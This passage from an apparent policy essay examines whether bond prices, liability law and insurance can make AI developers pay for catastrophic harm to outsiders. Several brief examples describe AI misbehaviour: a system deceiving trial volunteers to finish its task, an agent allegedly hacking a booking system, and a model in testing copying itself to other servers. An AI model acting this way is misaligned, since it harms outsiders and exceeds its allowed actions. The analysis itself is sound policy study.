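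Traders also have little to gain by correcting prices that understate the danger. A trader who thinks extinction is more likely than prices imply can bet that bond prices will fall, but she makes money only if other investors come to agree while she still has time to spend it. She could instead borrow heavily and spend the money now, but banks limit unsecured lending, and she would have to repay the debt if she survived, which is the outcome many people sensibly plan for.

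### What happened to bonds when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi tested how investors react to news about AI. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked the yields on US government bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it. The simple theory predicts that yields would have risen if investors had seen each release as a step towards either great wealth or extinction.

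Instead, yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they estimated a 3.9% probability of so large a change over a window of 15 trading days on each side of the date. Over 30 days on each side, the probability was 13.2%, which is not significant by the usual standards.

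They also divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a prediction website. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress. For these, the probability of a chance result was 0.7% over the shorter window and 4% over the longer one. One release came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, but the pattern did not depend on any single date.

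The meaning of the fall is much less clear. In a simple model with γ = 2, the average release either lowered the annual growth that investors expected by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance they assigned to an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. Over 30 releases, the reductions in that chance total 2.93 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, unless other news raised it along the way. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these changes may seem surprisingly large.

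They also found that inflation-protected bonds and ordinary bonds that pay on the same date changed in price relative to each other, at least over longer periods. A change in the chance of extinction would have moved both prices equally, so it cannot fully explain the price changes.

Several other explanations do not require investors to have become less hopeful or less afraid. According to the economist Caleb Maresca's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI can raise growth in his model from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. This could happen if the gains go to people who own shares, while those who rely on safe bonds expect to earn less and save more. Alternatively, the wealthy may save much of what they gain from AI and put some of it into government bonds. Faster growth could also improve the US government's finances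 and make its debt safer, but the cost of insuring against an American default hardly moved around most of the releases, which counts against that explanation.

Björkegren found that the result depends on which models the study includes. Starting from an earlier version of the paper, he examined 47 models, 23 of them open-weight. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. If interest rates tracked only the fear of extinction, investors must have found open models alarming and closed ones reassuring, although the technology is much the same. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. Bond prices seem to respond to AI, but nobody can yet use them to estimate the danger reliably.

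Even a clear signal would not discipline the developers, because any rise in interest rates from fear of extinction would affect every borrower. Suppose a developer with $50 billion of debt paid for a safety measure that cut the yearly chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. By the formula, its interest bill would eventually fall by $50 million a year. A government with $30 trillion of debt would save $30 billion a year without doing anything. The developer would also save the same $50 million if a rival paid for the measure instead.

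## Can liability law make developers pay for harm to outsiders?

Companies that harm outsiders usually lose little beyond what the law makes them pay. An AI developer's financial reason to protect outsiders therefore depends largely on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. Someone who has no contract with a developer can still sue it under tort law, which covers car crashes, trespass and other civil wrongs that aren't breaches of contract.

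Liability affects a developer before anyone goes to court. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage to outsiders, and a court would certainly make the developer pay for all of it. The developer's expected liability is then $10 million a year, which lowers the company's value to shareholders and makes it slightly more likely to default on its loans. Shareholders and lenders both gain if the developer removes the risk for less than $10 million a year, whether or not they care about the victims.

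### How wildfires became a credit risk

Investors reacted to expected liability at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility that supplies much of northern California. California's courts make a utility pay for property that its equipment burns, even if the utility took reasonable care. In November 2018 a PG&E power line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in about a week, months before state investigators formally blamed the company. In January 2019 the rating agency S&P cut PG&E's credit rating to junk. The company filed for bankruptcy later that month, expecting claims of more than $30 billion from the fires of 2017 and 2018.

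Many of the victims bought their electricity from PG&E, so they were not strictly outsiders. But PG&E had a local monopoly, so they could not switch to a safer supplier. Since the company stood to lose few sales, the fall in its share price mainly reflected the liability investors expected it to face.

S&P also lowered the ratings of California's two other large private utilities that month, because the same law could make them pay for future fires. One of them, San Diego Gas & Electric, had not caused a major fire since 2007. A lower rating usually makes borrowing more expensive, so the company faced a cost for fires it had not yet caused.

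Liability also changed how PG&E ran its network. In October 2019 it cut power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses in dry, windy weather to stop its lines from starting fires. Such blackouts spoil food, close shops and endanger people who rely on medical devices. PG&E did not have to pay for most of those losses, and in 2023 the California Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over them. A company that has to pay for damage from fires but not from blackouts may cut power too readily.

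PG&E funded a trust for the fire victims with $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares, and the trust has paid about 70% of the losses it approved. PG&E's bondholders, by contrast, received new or reinstated bonds in the bankruptcy for the full amount they were owed.

### Negligence and strict liability

California's fire rule is a form of strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care.

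Following common practice is not always enough to count as reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs did without one, but the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and held that the tug should have had one. Likewise, an AI developer cannot excuse weak testing just because its rivals test no more. In principle, a court that compares the cost of a precaution with all the harm it would prevent is judging whether the precaution is worthwhile for society as a whole, because it counts outsiders' losses in full.

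Strict liability and negligence differ most when careful conduct still leaves a large risk. Suppose a developer would earn $300 million by releasing a model, but the release would do an expected $500 million of harm to outsiders even after every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would not release the model. Under negligence, it might, because a court that found its precautions reasonable would award the victims nothing.

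Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, favours strict liability partly for this reason. In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he argues that even the leading developers do not know how to build safe systems. He wants developers to wait if they aren't confident in a system, even if they have taken every precaution they know.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that a court can treat releasing a model as careless in itself. He cites the British judge Lord Reid, who said in 1951 that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would accept a developer's claim that nobody could have prevented its model's dangerous behaviour.

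Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that AI also benefits people who do not pay for it. If the release in the example would bring the public $1 billion of benefits that the developer could not charge for, society would gain overall, but strict liability would still stop the release. The same problem arises with single answers, such as those chatbots give to the many people who ask about safe doses of common medicines. A developer that had to pay whenever somebody used such an answer for self-harm would make its model refuse too often, much as PG&E may have cut the power too often. Some supporters of strict liability would subsidise useful AI to offset this, but he thinks officials would struggle to direct a subsidy at each useful answer.

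The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has published a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. The institute compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting or storing explosives, which remain dangerous even with safeguards. But the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts probably won't impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Courts have generally refused to impose it on gun sellers, on the ground that the danger comes from how buyers misuse the guns.

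### What a victim has to prove

Under either rule, victims must show that the developer's system caused their loss. Under negligence, they must also show that the developer was careless and that more care would have prevented the harm. If an attacker uses an AI model to shut down a hospital, the hospital might have to prove that he used that developer's model, that the developer should have tested it further, and that further tests would have led to a safeguard that stopped him. If the hospital has an even chance of proving each point, and the three are independent, its chance of winning is one in eight, so the returned share is 12.5% even if the developer can pay in full.

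The Future of Life Institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the company holds the evidence. But law professor Anat Lior told Axios that a court need not look inside the software of an autonomous car that runs a red light, because the incident itself may be enough to establish fault. American courts have also relaxed the rules on causation when the defendant was clearly careless. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.

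Ramakrishnan would let juries infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as an AI agent that steals on its own initiative. This would help victims of loss of control more than victims of misuse, because a model that writes part of an attacker's program may appear to be working normally.

Because plaintiffs need proof, liability can also reward risky behaviour. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what users do with it, but a developer that lets people download its model usually has none. The second developer may therefore be safer from lawsuits, even though its model is easier to misuse. Negligence law partly corrects this, because a jury can count the decision to release the model against the developer. Liability may also discourage developers from looking for dangers, since a worrying test result could become evidence against them. Ramakrishnan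 concludes that lawsuits alone are inadequate and that governments urgently need to regulate the most advanced AI.

Some losses are too small for a lawsuit. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. That outsider had a real grievance, but few people would hire a lawyer over a missed class. Large financial losses can also go uncompensated, because American negligence law mostly covers physical injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan thinks that, without new rulings, a consumer might have no claim even if a developer's carelessness led its sales agent to defraud her.

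### When a criminal comes between developer and victim

A criminal who uses AI to attack a stranger owes her damages, but he may be in hiding or have no money. She could sue the developer instead, but the developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm.

That defence does not always work. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory storing anthrax had a duty to guard against theft, because a thief could foreseeably use the anthrax to kill. A court might say the same of a developer that let criminals steal a dangerous model. The developer's duty is less clear when a paying customer misuses a model that works as intended. Ramakrishnan rejects the view that the developer should have no duty in such cases, but he thinks courts may need to limit these claims so that developers do not withhold useful abilities from everyone.

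Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to take part. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse. The share of the harm from that misuse that developers pay for would fall, perhaps close to zero, so outsiders would depend on the certifiers to demand good safeguards.

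### Where the law stood in December 2026

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers throughout the United States. In 2025 a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product, which would subject it to special rules on defective goods. But those rules cover products that a company sells or distributes, so they would not help someone harmed by a stolen model or one the developer used only in-house. California has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

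Most of the best-known lawsuits concern harm to users, but one filed in December 2025 concerns harm to an outsider. A woman's estate is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced her son's delusions about her before he killed her.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Any individual can claim, whether or not she bought the product. She has to prove that the product was defective and caused her loss, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

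| Loss from a defective AI product | Can the victim recover it under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A passer-by's injury | Yes |
| A stranger's medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a neighbour's private property | Yes |
| Destruction of an individual's personal files | Yes, unless used for professional purposes |
| An individual's purely financial loss | No |
| A company's lost business | No |

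If a cyberattack shuts a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim under the directive, but the hospital would not. The AI company remains fully liable even if a hacker contributed to the harm. But the patient would have to show that the AI system was defective, which may be hard if it gave the attacker the same help it gives honest programmers. The company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defence. That defence could matter for loss of control, which researchers do not yet know how to predict. The EU abandoned a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in early 2025.

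A draft US bill called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This would address the most obvious legal gap for loss of control, but it would do less about misuse if courts decided that a model had done exactly what its user intended. The bill had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

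### Harm larger than the firm

However strict the law, a court cannot collect more money than the defendant has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell examined what this does to a firm's behaviour. If a firm has assets W and could cause harm H, the most it can lose is the smaller of the two:

firm's loss = min(H, W)

Suppose an AI disaster would do $5 trillion of harm and the developer has assets of $1.5 trillion. Cutting the chance of the disaster by one percentage point is worth $50 billion to society (1% of $5 trillion). It is worth at most $15 billion to the developer (1% of $1.5 trillion), or 30% of the benefit to society, because the developer can't lose more than its assets. The developer would therefore turn down a measure that cost $20 billion, even if it knew it would lose in court after a disaster.

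Lenders and shareholders also can't lose more than they put in. They would demand a higher return if a disaster became more likely, but once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the developer, they have no reason to care how much larger it gets. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it will choose the more profitable way.

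In a 2026 post quoted in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026), Ball imagined a cyberattack that used one of Anthropic's models and did $5 trillion of damage when the company was worth $800 billion. He argued that a company has little incentive to avoid a disaster that would leave it so far past insolvency if avoiding it is costly.

Baker thinks "little" is too vague. He assumes that a company worth $800 billion would be bankrupt after losing $400 billion, because much of its value would vanish in the crisis. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $500 million to society but only 8% as much, $40 million, to the company.

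The gap in spending is smaller than that, because the first precautions usually do the most good. The figures in Baker's model imply that every $20 million of spending cuts the risk by about 90%. The company would spend $13.3 million, or 38% of the $35.2 million that would be best for society. But that would leave about $109 million of expected harm, compared with $8.7 million if it spent the full amount.

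### Evidence from oil wells and factories

Economists have found the judgment-proof problem in polluting industries, though nobody has tested it on an AI catastrophe. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied oil and gas producers in Texas, many of them small firms that could abandon a leaking well and go bankrupt. In the early 2000s the state began requiring producers to buy bonds that would help pay for the clean-up if they failed to do it. A firm with up to ten wells needed a bond of $25,000, and one with 100 or more needed $250,000.

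About 6% of oil producers left the industry almost immediately. They were mainly small firms, and were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. The smallest 80% of the remaining producers cut their oil output by about 4% on average. Environmental outcomes, including groundwater contamination, improved sharply. Some firms had apparently been profitable only because they could leave others to pay for the damage.

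Larger companies can get similar protection by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a 1998 US Supreme Court decision that made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The decision changed little in parts of the country where courts already protected parent companies. Elsewhere it increased their protection, and subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% relative to those of other plants. The increase seems to have come from lower investment in pollution control rather than higher production.

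These effects are moderate, and most of the plants kept operating within environmental law. A leading AI developer also has more to lose from bankruptcy than a small oil producer. But a modest bond could help cover the Texas producers' clean-up bills, whereas no bond of that kind would cover $5 trillion. If courts started to award large damages for AI accidents, developers might also move their riskiest work into subsidiaries with few assets.

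### Can negligence do better against a firm that cannot pay?

Negligence gives a firm an incentive that strict liability does not, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion, could cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose between three safety programmes. The costs in the last two columns include what the developer spends on the programme.

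| Programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the firm under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would do best with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the firm picks the basic one. Suppose instead that courts apply a negligence rule and regard the advanced programme as reasonable care. The firm then chooses the advanced programme, because it would pay $50 million for it and owe no damages, while it would expect to pay $60 million with the basic one.

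Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability would also encourage the firm to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on his figures the incentive is too weak. If courts accepted nothing less, the firm would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of at most $100 million, so it would do better to buy the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. A court that demanded the best standard would then get a worse result than one that demanded less. The comprehensive programme would be worthwhile for the firm only if it had to pay for the danger before a disaster happened, or if somebody else shared the programme's cost.

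### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would charge the developer for both the limited harm and the larger risk it took. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil explains that the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

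An article in Noema magazine gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people into taking part, and some fall ill. The patients can sue for their injuries. But a system that deceives people to finish its task may do so again when more is at stake, so the case also reveals a danger of harm for which nobody could collect damages.

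The principle can be written as

q₁ × D₁ + q₂ × D₂ + … = U

Here U is the expected harm that the developer could never pay for, each q is the chance of one kind of smaller accident, and each D is the punitive award for that accident. If there is only one kind of smaller accident, D = U / q.

In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer could not pay $195 billion of the $200 billion. With the basic programme, U is 1% of that, or $1.95 billion. If the chance of a smaller accident is 50% with either programme, the punitive award is $3.9 billion. With the comprehensive programme, U is $195 million and the award is $390 million. Including punitive damages, the firm expects to pay $2.01 billion with the basic programme and $400 million with the comprehensive one, the same as the cost to society. Both figures leave out compensation for the smaller accident, which is the same either way. The firm therefore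 chooses the comprehensive programme.

The scheme fails if small accidents are rare. If the chance of one is only 2%, the award should be $97.5 billion with the basic programme and $9.75 billion with the comprehensive one. The firm cannot pay either, so it expects to lose at most another $100 million and returns to the basic programme. In a post for the research institute LawAI, Weil accepts that liability does not deal well with catastrophes that are unlikely to give such warnings. He also says that courts could not reasonably hold a developer liable for the harm that follows when its progress leads rivals to hurry.

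The sums would be very large for the most serious dangers. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagined a system that had one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. If each life is worth $10 million, close to the figure American regulators use, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second. If the chance of a smaller accident were 10%, a court would have to add $810 billion to the compensation for that accident to cover both risks.

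American law would not allow such an award today. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. If the deceived patients received $50 million, punitive damages would normally have to stay below $500 million. Legislators could remove the recklessness requirement, but they could not override the constitutional limit.

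Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and experts' estimates of such risks differ enormously. Weil replies that individual awards can be wrong as long as they are about right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. In a commentary for LawAI, he adds that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of its size. That is fair, but a single mistaken verdict could bankrupt a company, whereas a regulator can ask for a second test.

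Developers might also prevent the smaller accidents that warn of a catastrophe without making the catastrophe less likely. A firm could train its model to avoid the kinds of deception that lead to lawsuits but leave the underlying fault in place. Weil would therefore set the highest awards for accidents whose prevention would most reduce the risk of catastrophe. To do that, a court would need to understand why the model misbehaved, which even its developer may not know.

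### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes keeping ordinary damages but making other developers pay whatever the responsible developer cannot. He takes the idea from the American funds, financed by other insurers, that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was.

Suppose five developers have $1.5 trillion each, and one of them causes $5 trillion of harm. It pays $1.5 trillion and goes bankrupt, and the other four pay $875 billion each. A measure that cut the chance of this harm by one percentage point would now save the first developer an expected $15 billion and its rivals $35 billion. The total is $50 billion, so the returned share for the industry as a whole is 100%.

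If the measure costs $25 billion, the first developer still won't pay for it alone. But its rivals could contribute $10 billion, share their own safety tools, or refuse to deal with the developer until it improved. In Coase's terms, five companies can bargain far more easily than 100 million outsiders, and they have the experts to check that the work gets done, though each rival would prefer the other three to pay. Friedman suggests explicitly exempting such safety agreements from competition rules.

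Sharing losses can make firms careless, but Friedman's basic design limits this problem because rivals pay only after the responsible firm has run out of money. That firm can lose $1.5 trillion with or without the scheme. Friedman also considers helping the firm before it goes bankrupt, for example if it is close to a safety breakthrough. That would weaken its incentive to be careful, just as expecting a rescue weakens a bank's, though he suggests making the firm repay the money later.

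Setting the shares would be harder. Friedman suggests a formula based on factors such as a developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These measure a developer's size better than its carefulness, so a company that doubled its spending on safety would owe as much as before unless the formula also counted its safeguards. The scheme could also bankrupt careful companies after a rival's disaster, and it would not reach foreign developers outside the jurisdiction of the country's courts.

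Lee, Mayers and Smith (1997), in *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking*, found that American insurers owned by shareholders made riskier investments after states introduced insurance guaranty funds, probably in part because policyholders who expect a fund to pay their claims have less reason to choose a sound insurer. By contrast, most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have chosen the developer, so compensating them would not make them less watchful.

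Friedman's scheme also depends on victims first winning their case against the developer. If a court finds that the developer was not negligent, or cannot tell whose model the attacker used, there are no unpaid damages for rival developers to share.

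## Can insurers put a price on catastrophic AI risk?

When an AI developer buys liability insurance, the insurer promises to cover what the developer owes to people it harms, including people who have never heard of either company. The insurer therefore loses money when outsiders get hurt. Unlike them, it has a contract with the developer and can bargain by raising its price, inspecting the developer's safeguards or refusing to sell.

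If an insurer sells a policy that pays up to $10 billion and estimates a 1% chance each year of a disaster that uses up the whole amount, it has to charge at least $100 million a year. If a new safeguard would halve that chance, the insurer could cut the annual premium by $50 million and be no worse off. The developer would then have a reason to spend up to $50 million a year on the safeguard, before anyone had suffered harm or gone to court.

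Insurers have made older technologies safer. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. The association writes model safety codes that most American states and cities adopt. Car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new cars. LawAI explains that insurers do this for commercial reasons, because lower risks mean lower premiums, which attract customers, and because every accident they prevent after selling a policy saves them money.

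### Moral hazard

Insurance can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else will pay for the damage. A developer with a fixed premium would save nothing on insured losses by adding a safeguard. Insurance therefore protects outsiders only if the insurer puts more pressure on the developer to be careful than the policy removes.

Insurers can apply that pressure by leaving the client to pay the first part of any loss, adjusting the premium as the risk changes, monitoring the client, and refusing claims from clients who break the policy's terms. Research on drivers suggests that these tools matter. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites one study that found strong evidence of moral hazard as more drivers took out insurance. In another, drivers who let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount were safer than average to begin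 with and then became 30% safer. Those drivers volunteered, so others might respond less.

An insurer cares only about losses its policy covers. Suppose an AI disaster would do $5 trillion of harm and the policy pays at most $20 billion. Cutting the chance of the disaster by one percentage point would be worth $50 billion to society but only $200 million to the insurer. The insurer also loses nothing if the law does not make the developer pay, or if the policy excludes that kind of harm. According to Trout, developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a foreign state used an AI model to shut down a power grid, the insurer might be able to cite two of those exclusions.

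### Which accidents could insurers prevent?

The first step in Trout's framework is to look for reasons a firm would take too little care without insurance, such as fierce competition, overconfidence or the hope of a government rescue. If there are none, insurance can only add moral hazard. The second step is to consider whether an insurer would have the means and motive to correct the problem.

He also separates product accidents, which hurt customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt outsiders. The table gives his AI examples.

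| | Product accident | Non-product accident |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer follows a model's bad advice and suffers minor harm | A model reproduces a stranger's copyrighted work |
| Rare, with losses above $100 million | A coding agent adds a bug that shuts down a client's widely used platform | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

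Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm third parties. Customers can punish a developer for product accidents by leaving, so insurers have less to correct there. Third parties can't do this, but if accidents that harm them are frequent, the developer at least learns from a steady stream of claims. Catastrophes are too rare for the developer to learn this way, and a manager who stays in a job for three years will probably never see one.

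He does not think developers' inability to pay is the main problem. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance, and Alphabet or Microsoft could pay that much themselves. But that limit reflects how much insurers can cover rather than how much damage AI could do. In a $5 trillion disaster, a $20 billion policy would add little to what a large developer already stood to lose, though it would make much more difference to a startup with few assets.

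Trout puts more weight on the race between developers. An insurer that covered all of them would not care which one won, so it could insist on safeguards that each would hesitate to adopt alone. It could also pay for research that no single developer would fund. Suppose a $30 million project would cut the expected liability of each of five developers by $10 million. None of them would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would save $50 million in expected claims.

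Insurers may also judge rare dangers more soberly than startup founders do. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, so they have to study events that might happen once in 200 years. An overconfident developer is likely both to release a dangerous model and to see no need for insurance, which is one reason Trout wants the law to make developers buy it.

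Competition between insurers could spoil these advantages. One insurer's research would help its rivals' clients, and the cheapest quote might come from whichever insurer most underestimated the danger. Trout therefore proposes a narrow mandate that would lead to one specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual, owned by its policyholders. The mandate would cover only catastrophes and leave routine accidents to the ordinary market. Developers could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that a company sets up to insure itself, because a captive has the same owners as the developer and so puts no one else's money at risk.

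Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that insures AI agents, though he says it did not fund his research. Rajiv Dattani, one of the startup's founders, makes a similar proposal in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). He wants a mutual to enforce standards, have developers review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. The company could gain from a law that expanded AI insurance. But Trout sees little case for making developers insure the smaller accidents that AI insurance startups cover now, which counts against reading his paper as a sales pitch. A greater weakness is that his framework rests mostly on economic theory, and he does not estimate how much insurance would improve safety.

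### The lesson of cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a scholar of cybersecurity policy, are much less hopeful. In a 2025 paper on the limits of regulating AI safety through liability and insurance, they use the record of cyber insurance to argue that insurers often fail to make their clients safer. Trout cites their finding that insurers help clients reduce their liability by hiring lawyers who hide damning information, even though this increases the risk of harm.

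If hackers break into a hospital's network, a frank report on how they got in would help that hospital and similar ones prevent the next attack. But patients whose records the hackers stole could use the same report to show that the hospital was careless, so an insurer that expects to pay those patients may prefer that nobody writes it. An AI developer's insurer could likewise prefer that nobody records dangerous behaviour in testing.

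Trout regards this as the most severe way insurance can fail. His remedy is clearer and stricter liability, because a developer that has to pay however careful it was saves nothing by hiding evidence of carelessness. Some temptation to hide evidence would remain, because even under strict liability, victims have to prove that the developer's model caused their loss, and the developer's records may be the only proof.

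Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* makes the optimistic argument that AI companies will develop clearer safety standards if insurers refuse to cover companies that have none, and it cites cyber insurance as a precedent. According to CSIS, insurers' requirements did much to determine how companies protected their networks while Congress spent decades debating cybersecurity laws. But CSIS also reports that the market took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a reliable way to verify that clients had the protections they claimed.

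An insurer of catastrophic AI risk with five enormous clients could afford to station engineers at each of them, which a cyber insurer with thousands of small clients cannot. But a cyber insurer learns within a few years whether its requirements work, from how often its clients get hacked, while an insurer of AI catastrophes might collect premiums for decades without learning whether its inspections had made any difference.

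### Insurers are leaving AI out

Most business policies written before generative AI became common did not mention it, so they generally covered the harm it caused. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures somebody or damages their property.

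The broadest clause excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower versions. An insurer can exclude only personal and advertising injury, or only the injuries and damage that a client's products and completed work cause.

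More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and a news report in April said that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission earlier. AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Berkley's proposed wording applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose its cover because of a false allegation about a chatbot.

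Insurers have little past data for pricing these claims, and they fear that many will arrive together. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer will almost always pay between $70 million and $130 million a year, so it can set a premium with some confidence. Now suppose all 10,000 use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance a year of a fault that hits them all. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one.

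Excluding AI claims from insurance has mixed effects on third parties. It removes moral hazard, since a business that has to pay its own AI claims has more reason to be careful. But a small business may be unable to pay its victims, and an insurer that no longer covers AI harms has no reason to inspect how its clients use AI.

Some insurers sell AI cover and examine what they insure. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance, and underwriters at Beazley ask clients how they govern their use of AI. CSIS puts the top limits on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI has reportedly arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors in its copyright settlement.

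Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning is easy to believe, even though companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus. Trout puts the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers, the money they hold beyond what they expect to owe, at about $1.1 trillion. A $5 trillion disaster would cost more than four times that amount, and the same surplus also has to cover hurricanes and car crashes.

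In September 2026 CSIS proposed four steps to bring insurers back:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a database of AI incidents, modelled on the one to which pilots report near misses.
- State insurance commissioners would convene a working group with federal officials before the exclusions become standard.
- Governments would license independent organisations to verify how companies manage AI.
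- Congress would prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that hit many policyholders at once, to be introduced in stages.

CSIS mainly wants American businesses to adopt AI faster, but the database and the verification would also help insurers tell careful clients from reckless ones. However, the backstop could give insurers less reason to prevent the largest losses if the government covers those losses without charging for them. Trout cites evidence that the American backstop for terrorism insurance created more moral hazard among insurers than similar schemes did in other rich countries.

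A database of past incidents would help little in estimating the risk of disasters that have never happened. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that the government make insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does with terrorist attacks. If the insurers' estimates differed by a factor of a hundred, regulators would at least know that the estimates were unreliable.

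### How nuclear insurance works

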